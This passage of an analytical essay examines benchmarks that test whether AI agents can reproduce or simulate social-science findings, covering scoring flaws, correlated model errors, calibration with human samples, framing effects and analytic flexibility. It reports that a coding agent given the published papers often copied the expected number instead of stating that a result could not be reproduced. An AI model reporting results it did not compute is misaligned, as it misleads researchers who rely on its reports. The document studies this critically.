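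### Why the failures matter

Because ReplicatorBench includes 19 failed replications, an agent that always answered "yes" without looking at the data would get only 20 of the 39 verdicts right. GPT-5-mini got 19 right. The nearly even split is also fairly realistic, since about half of the claims in SCORE's larger project replicated.

Another benchmark shows that models can be biased towards agreeing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the original data and code for 54 papers. This is the easiest version of the task, and the leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, an older benchmark of the same kind, now lists it as solved. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the 221 questions correctly. Ten of the questions had missing data or code, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code recognised all ten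 in every run.

When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agent the published papers, its overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5%. But its accuracy on the ten impossible questions fell to 63.3%, because it tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it couldn't calculate one. A benchmark containing only reproducible results would have shown the improvement but not this drop.

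ReplicatorBench doesn't show how strong this tendency is in its own agents, because Nguyen and colleagues average precision and recall over successful and failed replications. The averages for GPT-5 exactly fit a split of 21 and 18 studies, but not one of 20 and 19. In that case GPT-5 got 14 of the 21 right and 16 of the 18. If the 21 are the failed replications, GPT-5 endorsed up to a third of the claims it should have rejected, but if they are the successful ones, it was too sceptical.

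### Could PAS score a reanalysis?

Applying the PAS formula to the published test and the agent's recomputed test would give a misleading result. PAS, as Liu and colleagues define it, treats the human effect and the agent's effect as independent, but when an agent recomputes a result from the original data, there is only one population and one effect.

Suppose the published data give a 60% probability that the effect exists. An agent that reproduces the analysis perfectly also gets 60%, and its PAS is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If a coding mistake makes another agent almost certain of the effect, that agent scores 0.60. The mistake raises the score because the formula doesn't account for the fact that both probabilities came from the same data.

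A matching result from the same data shows that the calculation was right, but it adds no evidence that people in general judge as Knobe's participants did. If the people he met in the park happened to be unusually harsh on chairmen, every analysis of their answers will reflect that. Someone who treated the original analysis and the recomputation as independent evidence would multiply the Bayes factor of 91,000 by itself and get about 8 billion, even though the recomputation added no new participants.

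The size of a normal disagreement changes too. If two estimates have the same standard error SE, and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

SE × √(2(1 − r)).

For an exact recomputation, r is 1 and the difference should be zero. For a new sample of the same size, r is 0, and with Knobe's standard error of 0.26 a typical difference is 0.37. A different reasonable analysis of the same data usually falls in between. A score that allows for this needs an estimate of r, which one can get by resampling the dataset many times and running both analyses on each resample.

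Simpler measures are probably better for most purposes. For reproducibility, one can compare the numbers directly, as Miske and colleagues did. For robustness, one can count how many reasonable analyses reach the same conclusion. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers. For one of them, every valid analysis found an effect in the same direction as the paper, but only 30% found it significant. PAS makes more sense for comparing an original study with a replication on new people, where the samples are independent. It would not suit ReplicatorBench, which compares the agent's verdict with that of a human team using the same new data.

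Agents' errors are also correlated. In 85% of Holtdirk and colleagues' studies, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were either both within 0.05 of the original effect or both outside that range, compared with about 58% if their successes were unrelated. Some datasets are harder than others, but models may also share habits. Gao and Xiao found that Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each had stable preferences for particular measures, so five runs of one model are less informative than analyses by five independent analysts.

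## What a score supports about scientific reliability

Suppose a future agent gets a PAS of 0.85 on HumanStudy-Bench. In the second paper, the best agent so far, GPT-5 Nano with a backstory, scored 0.589. Liu and colleagues also simulated new human samples, assuming the published effects were correct, and these samples scored 0.848 on average. By this measure, the future agent would match a human replication.

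An agent's score doesn't by itself support the premises people would need to conclude that the agent can replace participants in a new study, that the findings it reproduces are more likely to be true, or that it is a trustworthy source on science.

### Replacing people in a new study

The argument for replacing people goes roughly like this:

- The agent got the same results as people in the benchmark's experiments.
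- The new experiment resembles those experiments.
- The agent's remaining errors won't distort the new result.

A high PAS supports only part of the claim that the results were the same, because PAS does not measure the size of an effect. Today's agents get the direction right for only about half of the effects people show, and 54% of those are less than half or more than twice the published size. Very roughly, then, a quarter of the effects have both the right direction and a size between half and twice the published one. Direction is enough for a researcher using a pilot study to decide whether an idea deserves a human study, but deciding how many people to recruit also requires the size.

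Resemblance between models and people is harder to establish. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) use the term "heuristic validation" for showing that a model matches people in some experiments and then trusting it in related ones. They object that nothing guarantees the match will carry over, particularly if the model's training data included the old experiments but not the new ones. In a review they cite, only one of 53 studies comparing models with people tested predictions on new scenarios.

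Experiments that look similar can also give very different results. In Cui and colleagues' replication, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the topic was socially sensitive. In HumanStudy-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 with role-play instructions scored 0.62 on social psychology and 0.26 on strategic games.

One reply is to define the relevant experiments in advance and sample from them. A researcher could list every version of a bargaining game with two to ten players and stakes from $5 to $100, then draw some at random and run them with both people and the agent. Hullman and colleagues describe a project by Manning and Horton that did something similar, using one part of the sample to choose prompts and another to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole list, with an ordinary margin of error, even if the model had memorised some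 versions. A HumanStudy-Bench score can't be extended to other experiments in this way, because the benchmark's twelve classic studies aren't a random sample from a larger set.

The premise about errors can fail even when a model predicts individuals very well. Suppose that 55% of people say yes after reading a message and 45% say yes without it. A model predicts 90% of individual answers correctly in each condition, but its mistakes can go in different directions:

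| The model's mistakes | Yes with message | Yes without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in both directions | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Towards yes with the message, towards no without | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Towards no with the message, towards yes without | 45% | 55% | −10 points |

Simulating more participants makes a wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predictions with 90% accuracy biased an estimate by about 30%, and the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

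In principle, a researcher could show that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the treatment, but this requires human answers from the new experiment. A researcher who had enough of those answers would not need the simulation.

### Combining 100 people with 10,000 predictions

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for research meant to confirm a hypothesis. The researcher collects some human answers in the new study and uses them to correct the model's errors. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average like this:

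estimate = people's average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for many others).

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether they would sign a petition, and 40 say yes. A model reads each person's demographic details and predicts that 55 of the 100 will say yes. It also predicts a yes from 58% of 10,000 other people in the same population.

The weight λ controls how much the predictions count. At λ = 0, the estimate is the human 40%. At λ = 1, it is 40 − (55 − 58) = 43%. This is the same as subtracting 15 from 58, because the model overestimated by 15 points where the researcher could check.

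The model's general tendency to answer yes affects both of its averages, so it cancels out. The remaining 3-point gap between the averages suggests that the 100 people happened to be slightly less keen on petitions than the population, and the formula adjusts for that difference.

How much to adjust depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If its predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.35, the best λ is about 0.34 and the estimate is 41%. Using λ = 1 would then be worse than ignoring the model, because the estimate would be only as precise as one from 75 people. With the best λ, the 100 people and 10,000 predictions are worth:

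| Correlation between predictions and answers | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.70 | 194 |
| 0.90 | 505 |

So far, gains in practice have been near the bottom of this range. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another project, which used 100 human answers from large surveys, gained up to 14%. Better models should help, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any method can predict their answers.

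The method works even with a biased model, provided that both groups come from the same population, the model has not trained on the answers it is predicting, and the human sample is large enough to measure the model's error. For randomised experiments, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives estimates of the average treatment effect that stay unbiased even in small samples. The design needs model predictions for every participant but human outcomes for only some.

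PAS isn't much use for predicting these gains. An agent could reproduce the percentage of yes answers in every condition, and so get a PAS near 1, while assigning those answers to the wrong individuals. Its predictions would then add no precision. HumanStudy-Bench can't detect this because it lacks the original participants' individual answers.

### Treating a reproduced finding as confirmed

A simulation that reproduces a published finding could reasonably count as a small replication if models reproduced true findings more often than false ones and if their answers were evidence independent of the published paper.

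A model's agreement with a paper is doubtful as independent evidence because the model may have learned the finding from the paper itself. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true, which is about the replication rate in this literature. Suppose also that the model reproduces 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones when it relies on its other knowledge of people, but that for some findings it just copies the published result.

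| Share of findings the model copies | Chance a finding is true if reproduced | Chance it is true if not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 52% | 20% |

If a model has copied a published result, reproducing it is almost no evidence that the finding is reliable. Copying can't explain a failure, though, because a model that had copied the result would have reproduced it. This supports using simulations more modestly, to choose which findings to replicate with people, as both Hullman and colleagues and *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* suggest.

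Models also fail to reproduce well-established effects, so a failure is only weak evidence that a finding is false. The hypotheses scored in HumanStudy-Bench all have some later support, yet the agents failed to reproduce about half of the effects. If they failed to reproduce 80% of false findings, then out of 100 findings, half of them true, they would fail on 25 true ones and 40 false ones. About 62% of the findings they failed to reproduce would be false, compared with 50% in a random selection.

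*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* tested four models on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated and five of which had not. Each model gave 1,000 answers per study at several temperatures. Mistral 7B did best among the settings highlighted in the abstract. It produced usable answers for 11 studies, and its results imply that it reproduced five of the seven that had replicated and one of the four that had not.

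Mistral's predictions of whether 11 studies would replicate have an F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of actual successes that the model predicted. Predicting that all 11 studies would replicate gives 0.78, so Mistral's F1 score isn't evidence of skill. Mistral was right about 8 studies, while predicting success for all of them would have been right about 7.

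The results also depended on temperature. The reported scores imply these counts for GPT-4o:

| Temperature | Reproduced, of those that replicated | Reproduced, of those that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| 1.0 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

At the higher temperature, findings that the model reproduced were less likely to be reliable. With so few studies, both this reversal and the good results could easily be due to chance. The paper also counts a model that gives nearly identical answers in both conditions as failing to reproduce the finding, even if the lack of variation made it impossible to calculate an effect. Such a failure shows that the model's answers are too uniform, but it is weak evidence about the finding.

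Weak evidence from simulations can still help in choosing which findings to replicate first, because a wrong flag only leads to a human study that confirms the finding. To be worth using, simulations would have to predict replication better than information already available, such as the original sample size and p-value. Skipping a replication because a model had reproduced the finding would be a more serious mistake, since it would leave an error in place if the published literature is wrong and the model learned from it.

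### Human answers and correct answers

The last inference is that a model with a high score is a trustworthy source on science. This follows only if answering as people do means answering well, and if the answers a model gives as a study participant reflect its own judgement. The framing effect is a good test of both assumptions.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the first programme. The share of people choosing the certain programme falls from 72% in the first version to 22% in the second.

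An adviser whose recommendation changed like that would be a bad one, because the outcomes are identical. But a simulated participant has to change its choice to reproduce the finding. Compare three imaginary models on this test, each with the original 307 participants:

| Model | Choices as a participant | Recommendations as an adviser | Approximate PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the wording | Same in both versions | Same in both versions | 0.03 |
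| Follows the wording | Change as people's do | Change as people's do | 1.00 |
| Follows the wording only in the role of participant | Change as people's do | Same in both versions | 1.00 |

PAS gives its lowest score to a sound adviser and can't separate the other sound adviser from the unsound one.

A similar split exists among real models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on risky choices. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to be rational and insensitive to whether choices were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational, more sensitive to wording and slightly more like people. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

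Results also depend on how a problem is presented. According to *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), framing effects disappeared in both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 when the problem was purely mathematical. Both models calculated that the options were equivalent and said they were indifferent every time.

However, a low PAS on framing doesn't show that a model is a consistent adviser. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave the disease problem to a model called Jev, which chose the certain programme 100% of the time with one wording and 97% with the other. Describing the outcomes as losses still raised the probability that Jev assigned to the risky programme by 34 percentage points on average, which wasn't enough to change most of its choices.

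Wording also affects the advice that models give. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and legal rights. One version of a question might give a 60% chance of success and the other a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers differed between versions in 32.4% of cases.

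Only 0.63% of cases were direct reversals between yes and no. The most common change was from uncertain to no when the question mentioned failure. In a smaller test, converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, so much of the problem seems fixable. Adding context may be a less reliable fix, since in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) it didn't remove the framing effect in most of the models, none of which were reasoning models.

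The answers a model gives as a participant do not always reflect its own judgement. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. GPT OSS 120b never followed the group on the standard version when the prompt described a routine group task, but it followed the group 83% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Some of those conforming answers included the correct line, followed by a statement that the model would go with the consensus.

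Bose found that the framing effect in GPT OSS 120b, one of the ten models in HumanStudy-Bench, likewise depended on whether the prompt named the effect, and was stronger with invented content. But the two Llama models in the Asch test almost never conformed under either label, so not all models behave this way.

These results suggest that one model could imitate human mistakes when asked and otherwise give sound advice. Getting a model to imitate them may take work, though. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that instructions could move o3 towards optimal play, but that getting GPT-5 to imitate a human novice was harder.

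Many of the benchmark's other experiments use questions with no objectively correct answer, such as how much to send in a trust game or whether Knobe's chairman acted intentionally. A model's answers to these questions reveal little about its scientific judgement. Testing a model as a source on science requires asking it scientific questions, such as whether wording affects people's choices, or giving it data to analyse.

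### One group of people, 252 simulations

A score depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model, but all three inferences leave those choices out. Psychologists call the freedom to choose among several reasonable methods analytic flexibility. It is dangerous because a researcher can try many methods and report only the one that worked.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. The real people had completed two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. Cummins varied four things:

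- the model, from a list of nine
- the temperature, or the amount of reasoning for reasoning models
- how much the prompt said about each person
- whether the model answered all the questions at once, one questionnaire at a time or one question at a time

The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 people, any correlation beyond about ±0.21 is significant. A researcher could therefore have reported a significant positive relationship, a significant negative one or none, using settings that would all have seemed reasonable.

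Small changes were enough to alter the result. The most accurate simulation used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.0. Changing only the temperature gave:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

With samples of 85, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.11. The standard deviation across the 31 usable simulations at a temperature of 0 was 0.37, so the settings clearly affected the correlations.

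The human result was noisy as well. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from those in a human half by 0.26, only slightly more. The average over all the simulations, 0.21, was also close to the human value. The main danger is therefore relying on one simulation, especially one chosen after seeing the results.

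Cummins then revisited a widely cited 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted people's answers to one survey question from their answers to others. They compared how strongly the items were related in the real and simulated data, and the two patterns correlated at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 combinations of settings on 500 of the survey's respondents. The 53 usable combinations gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A reader who saw only one of these results could conclude that the method worked very well or that it mostly failed, depending on the settings used.

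No combination of model and settings was best on every task. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal details did best on the Argyle task, but similar settings ranked at only the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires.

Both of Cummins's studies simulated surveys, so the ranges might differ for experiments. HumanStudy-Bench avoids some of this flexibility by fixing the temperature, the sample sizes and four agent designs. But its revisions showed that changing one study and the averaging rule can alter its conclusions.

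### What a benchmark should fix in advance

Cummins recommends deciding on the purpose, the human standard and the measure of success before generating any data. For a benchmark of published findings, that means fixing at least these things before anyone sees a score:

- Purpose: whether the score is meant to support predictions of direction, size or the spread of answers.
- Human standard: which studies and tests count, and whether the model has to match the original result or a later replication.
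- Agents: exact model versions, full prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and how many questions go into each prompt.
- Data: the number of simulated participants and complete runs, and what happens to refusals and answers that never vary.
- Scoring: priors, weights, baselines and any margin for calling two effects equivalent.

Fixing one set of choices makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on those choices. Lin argues that a claim that a model simulates people should hold up under changes to the prompt format, the task and the human population used for comparison. A benchmark could list several reasonable versions of each in advance and report the scores for all of them.

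Developers who tune their agents also need separate data for testing. Cummins chose the best settings on half the people and tested them on the other half. For the two questionnaires, the chosen simulation gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, almost exactly the human value of 0.165. In the second half, it gave −0.02, while the human value was 0.357. On the Argyle task, where each half had 250 people instead of about 42, the match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

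HumanStudy-Bench would have to split its studies instead, but it has only twelve, which are too few to split comfortably, and all of them are public. A larger benchmark could keep some studies private and use them only for the final score.
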